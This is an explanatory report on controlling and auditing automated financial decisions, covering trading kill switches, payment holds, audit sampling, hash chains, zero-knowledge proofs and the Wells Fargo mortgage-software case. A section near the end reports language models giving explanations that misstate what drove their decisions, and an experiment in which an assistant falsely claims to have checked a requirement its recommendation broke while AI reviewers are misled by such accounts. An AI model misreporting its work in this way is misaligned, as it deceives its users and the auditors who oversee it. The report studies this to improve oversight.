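- Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens.
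- If the firm wants to release an order that its controls have blocked, the risk team must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may do this only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade.

The last requirement is a useful compromise between hard and soft blocks. The trader cannot release the order alone, but a legitimate trade of unusual size can still go through.

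Five-second alerts would not have changed much at Citigroup, where hundreds of alerts had appeared in about that time. The law can require firms to have people watching, but it is harder to ensure that they recognise what they see. In 2024, EU supervisors examined firms' controls to follow up on the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most had built automatic checks into their trading, but that their methods often differed and were not always robust.

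### Who can stop a system, and what stopping costs

The EU regulation lets each firm decide who holds the stop control, but requires a policy for its use. Compliance staff must be able to use it themselves or always be able to reach someone who can. This helps when a trader is reluctant to stop a profitable algorithm or admit a mistake. As a further safeguard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires the exchange to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot do so itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

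ESMA says a firm that rents its algorithm from a supplier must also be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent or help. A contract that requires the firm to call the supplier's support line first would not meet this requirement.

Stopping a trading system can leave the firm with positions it doesn't want, because cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades. After its router stopped sending orders, Knight still owned billions of dollars of shares and had to sell them at whatever price it could get.

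Stopping the software can also leave a sensible trade half finished. Suppose a bank buys €100 million of shares from a client and its software sells matching shares elsewhere to cancel the risk. If a manager stops the software halfway, the bank still has €50 million exposed to the market. A 2% fall before trading resumes would cost it €1 million.

Other traders may suffer too. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning they make it easier for others to buy and sell. If several of them pulled out during the same scare, prices could move further. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorder, for example by withdrawing in stages.

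A manager facing a possible fault has to weigh these costs against the losses from waiting. Write p for the chance that the fault is real, L for the loss per minute if it is, t for the minutes needed to investigate, and C for the cost of stopping. It is better to stop immediately when

p × L × t > C

Suppose a real fault would lose $10 million a minute, as Knight's did on average, an investigation would take five minutes, and stopping the system would cost $1 million. Waiting for the investigation would lose $50 million if the fault were real, so the manager should stop the system as soon as the chance of a real fault exceeds 2%. At that threshold, 49 false alarms for every real fault would be acceptable. Few managers would feel comfortable with that record, so the bank should set the trigger in advance and not blame people for using it.

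The answer changes when the possible loss is smaller. If the fault would cost only $50,000 a minute, a five-minute investigation would cost at most $250,000, and stopping before investigating would never be worthwhile.

### Ten seconds to make a payment

Payments can leave even less time for a person to act. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. An employee who needs three minutes to check a payment would miss that deadline.

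Software therefore decides during those ten seconds whether to carry out the transfer or refuse it. But the ten seconds begin only when the bank receives the order, so there is time to act beforehand. The regulation requires banks to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and to warn the customer if it doesn't. Banks must also let customers set a maximum amount for their instant transfers.

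The name check is a soft block for customers, and it has the same weakness as Citigroup's warnings. A customer who believes a fraudster is from her bank's security team may dismiss the warning because the fraudster has told her to expect it. A maximum amount is stronger because she sets it when she is calm, although a fraudster may also persuade her to raise it.

### Four days to make a payment

UK law gives banks time to check suspicious payments. Most online transfers in the UK arrive within seconds, and a bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next working day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let banks hold a payment until the end of the fourth working day after receiving the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone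 else, such as the police. It has to tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids this, and cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

A hold makes individual review possible again. An employee can phone the customer, ask who requested the money and explain how similar frauds work. The delay may help even if the employee says nothing new, because the customer has time to talk to a friend or call the supposed recipient on a number she already has.

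Holding flagged payments delays honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, of which 200 are fraudulent and average £5,000 each. Its software flags 140 of the frauds and 1,000 honest payments. The bank then delays about seven honest customers for every fraud it holds, even though the software wrongly flags only one honest payment in a thousand.

Staff spend 20 minutes on each flagged payment, at £60 an hour, and manage to stop half of the flagged frauds. The monthly result is

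70 × £5,000 − 1,140 × £20 = £327,200

before counting the harm to honest customers. The holds are worthwhile if the delay costs those 1,000 customers less than about £327 each on average. The £50 assumed earlier for an overnight wait is well below that, though a delayed house purchase can cost far more.

A wider filter soon stops being worthwhile. If the bank flagged another 4,000 honest payments to find 20 more frauds, it would prevent another £50,000 of losses but spend about £80,000 on reviews and make 4,000 more people wait.

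Banks may hold too many payments because a missed fraud can lose them more money than a delay to an honest payment. British rules now require banks to reimburse many of the people tricked into paying fraudsters. If a bank delays an honest deposit for a house, the customer could lose the house, and the interest on the deposit is trivial by comparison. Four working days should be the limit for difficult cases, and a bank with enough reviewers could release most honest payments within an hour or two.

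### Which interventions work at which speeds

People can still control very fast systems, but they have to make most of their decisions before those systems act. The spending limits on AI agents described earlier also work this way.

| Time available | Example | What can work | What comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a second | One order from a trading algorithm | Hard limits on size, price and total exposure | Any human check of that order |
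| Ten seconds | An instant transfer | Refusal by software, and warnings or limits before the customer confirms | A phone call to the customer |
| Minutes | A trading system that keeps sending faulty orders | A stop control with a trigger fixed in advance | Finding and repairing the fault while trading continues |
| Hours or days | A held payment or a loan application | A person's review of the individual case | Very little, if the bank has enough reviewers |

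Slowing the process down can move a decision to a lower row. Payment holds are meant to do this, and the algorithm that spread Citigroup's sales over the day did it by accident. A delay helps only if someone uses it, and Knight did nothing with the almost hour and a half it had before the market opened.

### Drills that measure the delay

A bank can find out how quickly its staff would react by staging a fault. Testers could enter a basket 1,000 times too large in a copy of the trading system, without warning the people on duty, and record four times: when the software raises an alert, when someone understands it, when someone decides to stop the orders, and when the last order is cancelled. If staff take ten minutes to understand the alert and ten seconds to press the stop button, the bank should improve its alerts before the button.

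The drill should cover the difficult conditions in which real faults occur, which at Citigroup included a public holiday, a stand-in team and a missing price feed. It should also follow an order through every system it passes through. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which could not show how an erroneous order would travel from one to the next.

EU rules require firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year and to check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They don't set a maximum time for staff to recognise a fault. When the FCA reviewed ten trading firms in 2025, it found that all had adequate automatic checks on orders, although some had not made clear who was responsible for them. It published no figures on how quickly the firms could stop trading, so an outsider cannot tell whether a firm's stop control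 would work in two seconds or 20 minutes.

Banks already have useful data on soft blocks. They can record how many warnings each trader sees, how long the trader takes to dismiss them and how many are about real mistakes. If a trader sees 50 warnings a day and one in 10,000 is about a real mistake, a real one will appear about once every 200 working days, and by then the trader will be dismissing warnings out of habit. The bank should remove most of those warnings, or turn the few that matter into blocks that a colleague has to release.

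A bank could test whether holding payments prevents fraud by using transfers that its filter rates as slightly suspicious but currently lets through. It would hold a random half of them and call the customers. If 5% of such payments were fraudulent and the calls stopped half of those frauds, about 900 payments in each group would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The bank should also ask the honest customers how the delay affected them, because harms such as a failed house sale won't appear in its accounts alongside the fraud it prevented.

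## Can a decision be verified from its records?

When people can't intervene in time, or a bank doesn't let them, the main safeguard is a later check of the audit trail, which can be incomplete. At the European bank that barred overrides, the official systems had no record of the officers' repeated changes to applicants' data.

A complete record lets an auditor repeat the calculation behind a decision, and extra protection can expose later edits to the record. But the auditor needs evidence from outside the system to check whether the applicant's data were true.

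### What a record must hold

The table shows how the example lender might record its refusal of the applicant who had been in hospital.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, received online on 3 March 2026 at 10:14:07 |
| Inputs as received | Income £2,400 a month, rent £850, two missed payments in the past year |
| Source of each input | Income and rent from the applicant's form, missed payments from a credit reference agency's file retrieved at 10:14:09 |
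| Model version | Credit model 7.2 |
| Rule version | Policy rules 31, cut-off 9.1%, both in force since 16 February |
| Output | Predicted default risk 12.0%, all policy rules passed |
| Reasons | Without the two missed payments, the predicted risk would have been 7.0% |
| Action | Refusal, notice sent at 10:14:12 |
| Human acts | None before the notice. On 5 March at 14:20, reviewer R17 opened an appeal and read a hospital letter. At 14:41 she approved the loan because the letter explained the missed payments. |

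The auditor loads version 7.2, enters the stored data and should get 12.0% again. That is above the cut-off, so the refusal followed the lender's rules. If the auditor gets 8% instead, either the record is wrong or the lender used different software.

The lender has to store the applicant's data as it was when the decision was made, because looking it up again may give a different answer. If the credit reference agency corrected its file a week later, an auditor using the new file would be testing the decision on facts the lender never had. The lender also needs to record every run of an application, not just the last, and every human action, including appeals in which the reviewer changed nothing. Without records of those appeals, nobody could work out how often reviewers reverse a refusal.

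A bank should keep the finished model and record the equipment that ran it, because it might be unable to rebuild the model from the training data and settings alone. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) explain in *ZKBoost* that results from XGBoost, a program often used for gradient boosting, can vary with the hardware and with how the computer rounds decimals. A tiny rounding difference could move an applicant across the cut-off. If a model keeps learning from new cases, each update is a new version.

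### Hash chains

A log is an ordinary computer file. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened, and that intruders often do this to hide what they did.

A hash chain exposes such changes. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. In a hash chain, each record also includes the fingerprint of the record before it:

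fingerprint of record 501 = hash(contents of record 501 + fingerprint of record 500)

Suppose record 500 gives an applicant's income as £1,900, and an employee later changes it to £2,900 to make a bad approval look sound. The fingerprint of record 500 no longer matches the copy in record 501. The employee can change that copy too, but this changes the fingerprint of record 501, which then no longer matches the copy in record 502, and so on to the end of the log.

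Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild every later record. The lender should therefore send the latest fingerprint each evening to someone it doesn't control, such as its external auditor. A rebuilt chain would end in a different fingerprint from the one the auditor holds.

Hash chains have several blind spots:

- **False inputs.** If an officer enters debts of €10,000 for someone who owes €23,000, the chain preserves the false figure perfectly.
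- **Missing records.** A decision that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. An auditor has to compare the log with something else. If the lender sent 10,000 notices in a month but logged 9,988 decisions, 12 are missing.
- **Early edits.** Staff can change a record without trace until its fingerprint leaves the bank. Sending fingerprints every hour instead of every evening leaves them less time.

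### Apple Card and Horizon

Two well-known investigations show how much depends on who can change the records.

In November 2019 a software developer complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and set the limits. New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. For the customers who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as credit scores, debts and income. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

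The department needed enough data to compare applicants afterwards, but it didn't need the power to change any of these decisions when the bank made them. Its findings concerned discrimination, so they don't show that every credit limit was sensible. The official answer to the couple's complaint took more than a year, which shows why a bank should be able to explain a decision promptly.

Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to Britain's post offices, shows what can happen when people trust records that others can secretly change. When Horizon indicated that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded repayment from the sub-postmaster who ran it, and often prosecuted. From 1999 to 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

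The Post Office said for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some insertions could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. It also found that bugs could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

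Horizon was an accounting system, but a bank that buys its credit system from a supplier faces the same risk if the supplier's engineers can edit the log. The bank should ensure that their changes leave a record they can't remove. It could also print the fingerprint of each decision record on the customer's notice. If the record were later altered, the customer could show that it no longer matched the fingerprint.

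A hash chain would have exposed secret changes to finished Horizon accounts, but it would not have stopped the bugs. A transaction that the software recorded twice would have gone into the chain twice. An investigator would have needed outside evidence, such as till receipts or bank statements, to find the error.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A log tells an auditor which rule the bank applied to each person. An applicant who can't see the log has to take the bank's word for it. Kroll and colleagues wanted to give outsiders better evidence, and call what they were after procedural regularity. This means that everyone can know that the bank applied the same procedure to them and did not design it to disadvantage them personally. It has four requirements:

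- The bank uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the whole rule before it knows who will apply.
- Anyone with the rule and an applicant's data can reproduce the decision.
- If the decision involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result controls the random numbers.

Kroll and colleagues combine two tools from cryptography to verify decisions without publishing the model. Publishing it would not be enough, because the bank could still use a different one in practice. Applicants might also learn to manipulate a published model, and competitors could copy it.

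The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank runs its model and rules through a mathematical function and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work out the model or rules from the code, and the bank can't later find different ones that fit it. The bank keeps an opening key, which it can use to prove to a court which model and rules it committed to.

A cryptographic commitment alone doesn't stop a bank from lying. The bank could commit to a meaningless file or claim to have lost the key. A court would know that something was wrong but not what the bank had done, though it could presume that the bank had acted wrongly.

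A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap by showing that a statement about the sealed contents is true without revealing them. For example, Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

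A bank's proof uses far more complicated mathematics to do something similar. For a loan, the process would work like this:

1. On 1 March the lender publishes a commitment to its model, cut-off and policy rules.
2. When someone applies on 3 March, the lender makes a commitment to her data and another to the outcome.
3. It produces a proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed outcome.
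4. The applicant's software checks the proof. It also checks that the commitment to the rule is the one the lender published before she applied and uses for everyone else.
5. If she disputes the decision, a court can order the lender to open the commitments.

This would catch a manager who changed a rule for a friend and then changed it back, because the decision about the friend would carry a different commitment.

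A rule applied consistently can still be unfair to everyone in a group. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. Proof that a lender applied its model consistently would not help reliable tenants whose rent payments the model ignores.

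### What the proofs cost

These proofs were once far too slow for everyday lending. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that an earlier method needed about four minutes per query to prove the fairness of a tiny neural network with 130 adjustable numbers.

Franzese and colleagues cut the time by moving most of the work to a later audit. They wanted to stop a company from certifying a fair model and then using another one on customers. Each customer sends the auditor a commitment to her query, so the company can't alter it afterwards. The auditor later demands zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of answers. The step involving the customer took 0.23 seconds, so the example lender would need about 38 minutes of computing a month to run it for 10,000 customers. For logistic regression, a simple kind of model that many banks use for credit scoring, the audit took about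 0.005 seconds per query, averaged over all queries.

A bank may also want to prove that it trained a model as it claims, for instance without data it had no right to use. Melissaris and colleagues, two of whom work at JPMorgan, did this for a gradient-boosting model with 100 trees that predicted which of about 30,000 credit card customers would default. The proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one, and the bank's and auditor's computers exchanged 61 gigabytes of data. That is manageable once per model version, but the auditor's computer has to take part throughout, so the bank can't publish the proof for anyone to check.

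Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, tested whether a bank could prove a fairness statistic to its supervisor. They trained a model with four inputs on American mortgage applications from 2022 and measured the difference between its approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches. Each batch took about four seconds to prove, and the 32 proofs together took less than two seconds to check and filled 24.8 megabytes. The proofs showed a gap of 6.2 percentage points, close to the 6.5 points in the full test data.

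The difficulties Uddin and colleagues had are as useful as their result. An early proof was valid but covered too few applications (1,024), so it gave a gap of 14.6 points instead of the 9.1 in the full data. Later, one batch repeatedly crashed the software because a single application contained an absurd loan-to-value figure, probably a placeholder for missing data. When they capped extreme values, the gap in the full data fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points. Without the crashes, they could have produced a valid proof of a misleading number.

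A dishonest bank could also remove awkward applications before the supervisor chose the sample. Uddin and colleagues suggest making banks commit to the whole dataset when they file their regular reports, but they have not built this part. The statistic describes a group, so a refused applicant could not use it to check whether the bank had treated her correctly. The researchers designed the system around the American guidance that regulators replaced in April 2026, although the method would work under other rules.

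Banks have less demanding options than zero-knowledge proofs. They can run the check on a secure chip, which is much faster but requires everyone to trust the chip's maker. A supervisor can also inspect the model in confidence. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful for customers and campaigners, who have no right to inspect the model themselves.

### How many cases an auditor should check

A computer can rerun every decision if the records are complete, but a person usually has to check whether the inputs were true, for example by comparing a payslip with the form or phoning an employer. The auditor therefore needs to know how many cases to check by hand.

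Suppose 1% of the lender's decisions rest on wrong data. One random decision then has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that n random decisions are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than 5%, so that a lender with 1% errors would rarely pass by luck:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If an auditor checks 299 random cases and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, she needs 2,995 cases without an error. At half an hour per case, the smaller audit takes about 150 hours, or a month's work for one person. The larger one would take ten people a month.

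There could still be almost 100 errors among 10,000 decisions that pass the smaller audit. If the auditor finds one error in her 299 cases, she can no longer claim with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A sample of 473 would have allowed her one error, but she must choose the sample size in advance. If she kept adding cases until the result looked good, she could not claim 95% confidence.

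Errors can also cluster in a small group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 applicants have recently arrived in the country, and the lender has wrong data for 40 of them. Those 40 are 0.4% of all applicants, and a sample of 299 would miss all 40 about 30% of the time. If the auditor instead checked 14 of the newcomers, she would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The bank must not influence which cases the auditor checks. It should seal its records first, and the auditor should then draw the sample using a random number that neither side controls. Kroll and colleagues mention the random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every few minutes. They also warn that someone could use a computer to repeat a random draw thousands of times until it gives the result they want, so the auditor should set the time of the draw in advance.

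### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

An auditor can confirm that a lender followed its rules when it refused an applicant, but can't tell whether she would have repaid, because she never received a loan.

The random approvals described earlier can fill this gap. Suppose 1,000 applicants a month have a predicted risk of about 12%, and the lender approves one in 50 of them. After a year it has made 240 loans, at an expected cost of £160 each, or £38,400 in total. If the model is right, about 29 of these borrowers will default. If only 17 do, the model is probably too strict, because an accurate model would see 17 or fewer defaults only about one time in 100.

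The audit trail should record each applicant's chance of selection. With a chance of one in 50, each borrower represents 50 similar applicants, so the lender can estimate from 17 defaults that about 850 of the year's 12,000 applicants in this group would have defaulted if they had received loans. If the lender gave some applicants a higher chance than others, it would have to weight their results differently.

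Even this evidence arrives late. A lender that waits 12 months to see who defaults may by then have replaced the model.

### When audits compete for reviewers' time

Fraud teams also have to wait for results, because customers may take weeks to report a payment they didn't make. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied how many automated decisions such a team should audit. The same analysts check a random sample of these decisions and handle the cases the software's escalation rule sends them, so every audit takes time from another review.

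In Deng's system, software may approve payments automatically only when recent random audits show that few of them are fraudulent. Everything else goes to an analyst. He simulated this with public data on online purchases, assuming that audit results took three days to arrive and allowing at most 2% of automatic approvals to be fraudulent.

| Share of payments audited at random | Share of all payments that a person reviewed |
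|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Without enough audits, the team lacked the evidence to automate more payments and analysts had to decide them, but too many audits took up the analysts' day. Auditing 10% gave the lowest workload here, though the best rate differed in other datasets and with longer delays.

On one day in the simulation, the team had 6,643 finished audits of payments in the range it wanted to automate, and 85 of those payments (1.28%) were fraudulent. Allowing for chance, the calculated upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.91%, so the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals. Later, 41 of the 2,777 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

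Those audits were about 15 days old on average, and fraud can change quickly. Deng proves that old audits can't guarantee today's error rate unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast that rate can rise. When he assumed the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the average share of payments that the software could handle fell from 84.4% to 5.4%.

The same problem affects the auditor's 299 cases. If the error rate might have risen by half a percentage point since she drew the sample, she must show that the old rate was below 0.5% to be confident that the current one is below 1%. That takes 598 cases without an error.

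These results come from simulations in which an audit reveals the truth. A real analyst may misjudge a payment, and the results don't account for queues or shifts. The basic trade-off should still hold in any bank where the same people do both jobs.

### Why language models are harder to check

A scoring model gives the same answer each time if the bank uses the same model version, input data and computing environment. Getting the same answer again is harder with a language model.

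Suppliers often change or withdraw versions of their models, so a bank that records only a product's name may later be unable to find the model that assessed an application. The bank needs to record the exact version, the full instructions, every document the model read and every tool it used. Even with these records, it can't rerun the assessment if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks words partly at random. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked AI reviewers to judge identical material three times. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus changed their decision in about 1% of cases, but MiniMax M2.5 did so in nearly 17%.

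A single rerun therefore can't confirm a past decision. The bank has to store the original answer, and an auditor can run the case many times to see how typical that answer was. If a model refused an applicant but approves her in 19 of 20 reruns, the refusal was probably due to chance, and most people would find that hard to accept as a reason for being denied a loan.

A language model can also give a fluent explanation that doesn't describe what produced its answer. It might cite an applicant's income when the missed payments made the difference. The auditor can test the explanation by changing one fact at a time. If removing the missed payments turns most refusals into approvals and raising the income changes nothing, the stated reason was wrong.

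A bank can avoid much of this trouble by using the language model only to read documents. The model might extract an income of £2,400 from a payslip, and an ordinary scoring model would then make the decision. An auditor could check the figure against the payslip and rerun the scoring model to reproduce the decision exactly.

### Detailed explanations can mislead AI reviewers

Some organisations use one AI system to check another's work. Chen and colleagues found that giving the reviewing system a detailed account of every step can hinder the review.

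Chen and colleagues gave five AI reviewers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations were correct, and each of the rest broke one requirement. The reviewers always had the customer reviews that exposed the error. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work, from none to a long account in which the assistant claimed to have checked the requirement its recommendation broke.

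The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors with or without a long account, but long accounts led them to reject more correct work. When the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The reviewers often complained that they couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence was about.

Naming the restaurant helped a lot. With the longest account, it cut one model's wrongful rejection rate from 96% to 65%. Three of the five reviewers still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer, apparently because they treated anything unconfirmed as wrong. The two Claude models' rejection rates barely changed with length.

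Whether the detailed account benefits a bank depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In 1,000 cases, half of them flawed, the account would prevent about seven missed errors but cause 105 more wrongful rejections. If a missed error cost the example lender £5,000 and a wrongful rejection £500, the lender would save about £35,000 but lose £52,500.

Loan files differ from restaurant reviews, and errors in loan files are often hidden. A detailed account from the assistant might help a reviewer find these errors, or it might help conceal them. The experiment also did not test human reviewers. Still, a bank can keep a full audit trail without showing all of it to every reviewer. It could give the AI reviewer the evidence, labelled with its source, and leave the assistant's account of its own work for the auditor. The bank should also add cases known to be correct to the queue, without marking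 them, to check for wrongful rejections, since a reviewer that rejects everything will catch every error.

### What the AI Act requires banks to log

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for credit scoring from December 2027. Under Article 12, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that they log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

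Suppliers and banks must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

The Act doesn't list what a credit-scoring log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images. A bank might therefore log the time and result of each decision and argue that it has complied, even though nobody could rerun the decision from those entries.

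Six months is also too short for many audits. The study of the European bank that barred overrides measured defaults over 12 months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not have traced such defaults to the data its officers entered. American lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months.

A bank can't keep all its records forever, because the GDPR forbids it to hold personal data for longer than it needs. It could keep full records until a loan has ended and the time for complaints has passed, then remove names and addresses from the data it still needs to test its models. Refused applicants have no loan, so the bank should set a retention period for their records that is long enough for them to appeal and for an auditor to draw a sample.

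## Can harm found by an audit be put right?

Good records let an auditor find a mistaken decision, but by then the customer may have lost money or a home. This is the main weakness of allowing audit but not intervention. A bank can refund a wrongly charged fee months later with little lasting harm, but it can't return a house it has sold to someone else.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage software

In 2009 the US Treasury set up the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), which paid banks to ease mortgage terms for struggling borrowers so they could keep their homes. A bank earned $1,000 for each permanent modification and had to follow the Treasury's rules on who qualified. Wells Fargo used software to apply those rules.

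The calculation included attorneys' fees, up to a limit set by HAMP. Borrowers who later sued alleged that the software added the limit to the actual fees instead of treating it as a maximum, according to *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). If the fees were $2,000 and the limit was $1,500, the software would have used $3,500 instead of $1,500. Because of such overstatements, the bank refused some borrowers who qualified.

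The error lasted about eight years. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), which Wells Fargo accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the bank learned of the problem in late 2013. It reviewed the issue, concluded that the error had not hurt borrowers' chances of a modification, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications.

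The bank disclosed the error in August 2018, and the number of known victims then kept growing.

| Date of count | Borrowers wrongly refused | Of those, lost a home to a Wells Fargo foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018 | About 870 | About 545 |
| Lawsuits settled from 2020 | About 3,000 | 1,246 |
| CFPB order, December 2022 | About 3,200 accounts | Not given |

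The first two counts come from the bank, as reported by National Mortgage News and Fortune (2018). The 1,246 people in the third row include 741 whom the bank identified only after a court approved a settlement for the other 505. The rest of that row comes from a separate lawsuit, described in the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021), for about 1,830 borrowers whose homes Wells Fargo did not sell in foreclosure. Some still lost their homes, for example when another company took over the mortgage and foreclosed.

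Alicia Hernandez fell behind on the loan for her New Jersey condominium in 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. Three years later it sent her a letter about the miscalculation and a cheque for about $15,000. When it foreclosed, the bank had known about the error for more than a year, so a correction that worked might have saved her home.

### Could a reviewer have caught the error?

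A loan officer with the power to reverse the refusal would first have had to notice that the fee was wrong. She could have spotted the mistake in a single file if her screen showed the lawyer's invoice and the HAMP limit alongside the $3,500 total, but she would have had little reason to doubt the total on its own. Even then, approving that application would have helped one family and left the software unchanged.

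Rerunning the decision would not have exposed the error either, because the same software would have repeated it. An auditor would have needed a separate calculation, written from HAMP's rules by someone who had not worked on the bank's version.

The auditor would also have done better to check the fee figures than the final decisions, since the overstatement changed only some decisions. Suppose the fee was wrong in half of all files but changed the decision in only one in 200. Ten random files would almost certainly include a wrong fee, but she would need to check about 600 for a 95% chance of finding a wrong decision.

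Wells Fargo found the error in 2013 but misjudged its effects. A more reliable test would have been to recalculate every past refusal with the correct fees and list the results that changed. Repeating the test after the attempted repair would have shown that the fault was still there.

The bank had other warnings. In 2011 the OCC, its main regulator, ordered it to make sure it followed HAMP's requirements, and in 2015 found that it had not done enough. A year later the bank agreed to pay a $70 million penalty after the OCC found, among other things, that a different software error had led to about 184 wrongful refusals.

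### What the borrowers received

In August 2018 Wells Fargo set aside $8 million for compensation, according to UPI (2018). By 2022 the CFPB put the total at about $77.2 million, or roughly $24,000 per account.

The bank's first payments were usually between $5,000 and $15,000, and lawsuits added to them. Each of the 741 borrowers identified late was due a further $14,000 to $116,502, depending mainly on how much they had owed on their mortgage.

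These sums probably did not cover the whole loss. The borrowers' expert estimated that the first 505 borrowers lost at most $50 million, counting both the value they had lost in their homes and the extra cost of renting. Their settlement was worth $18.5 million, and about $4.5 million of that went to their lawyers. Wells Fargo argued that only the lost value in the homes, which the expert put at $22.9 million, should count.

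It is hard to be more exact because nobody knows what would have happened after a modification. Some borrowers might have kept their homes for decades, and others might have defaulted again. The court noted in its *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020) that a full calculation would require individual inquiries into matters such as each borrower's ability to pay.

The settlement proposed for the other 1,830 borrowers shows how much an early correction can help. A borrower who later received a modification would get $1,000, while one who had to sell for less than the mortgage debt, known as a short sale, would get $19,000. The two sides negotiated these amounts, so they are only a rough measure of the harm.

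Some people never heard about their compensation. The lawyers and the bank could not reach 52 of the 741 borrowers identified late, and at least 21 of those had apparently died without any known next of kin.

Another error in the same CFPB order was much easier to repair. Wells Fargo had promised to waive a monthly fee, usually $10 or $12, for customers who made ten debit card purchases or other payments. But it counted only debit card transactions, and only those that posted within the month. From 2012 to 2020 it wrongly denied the waiver to more than 4 million customers, and it is paying them more than $141 million, or about $35 each. This error lasted about as long as the mortgage software error and affected over 1,000 times as many accounts, but a refund repairs most of the harm. A refund may not be enough for a customer whose account went overdrawn because of the fee.

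### Compound's nine days

Compound is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a public blockchain that accepts deposits of digital currency and lends them out. It held about $18.5 billion in deposits in October 2021. It rewards lenders and borrowers with COMP, a token whose holders vote on changes to the programs.

On 29 September 2021, an update called Proposal 62 changed how the protocol shared out these rewards. It had received 729,781 votes in favour and none against, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). A fault in the update let some users claim far too much COMP.

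The protocol keeps a running index of rewards for each market. It pays a user the rise in the index since her last payment, multiplied by her balance. A new user's index begins at zero, so the program has to set it to the market's starting value. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm, had described this step in an audit of the original reward system.

Suppose the starting value is 100, the market's index is still 100 and a user has a balance of 50. She should receive (100 − 100) × 50 = 0 tokens. The new code moved her index from zero only if the market's index was greater than 100, when it should also have done so if the market's index was equal to 100. Her index therefore stayed at zero, and she could claim (100 − 0) × 50 = 5,000 tokens. Rekt, a website that covers failures in digital finance, quotes Kurt Barry's diagnosis that the programmer had typed ">" instead of ">=" in two places.

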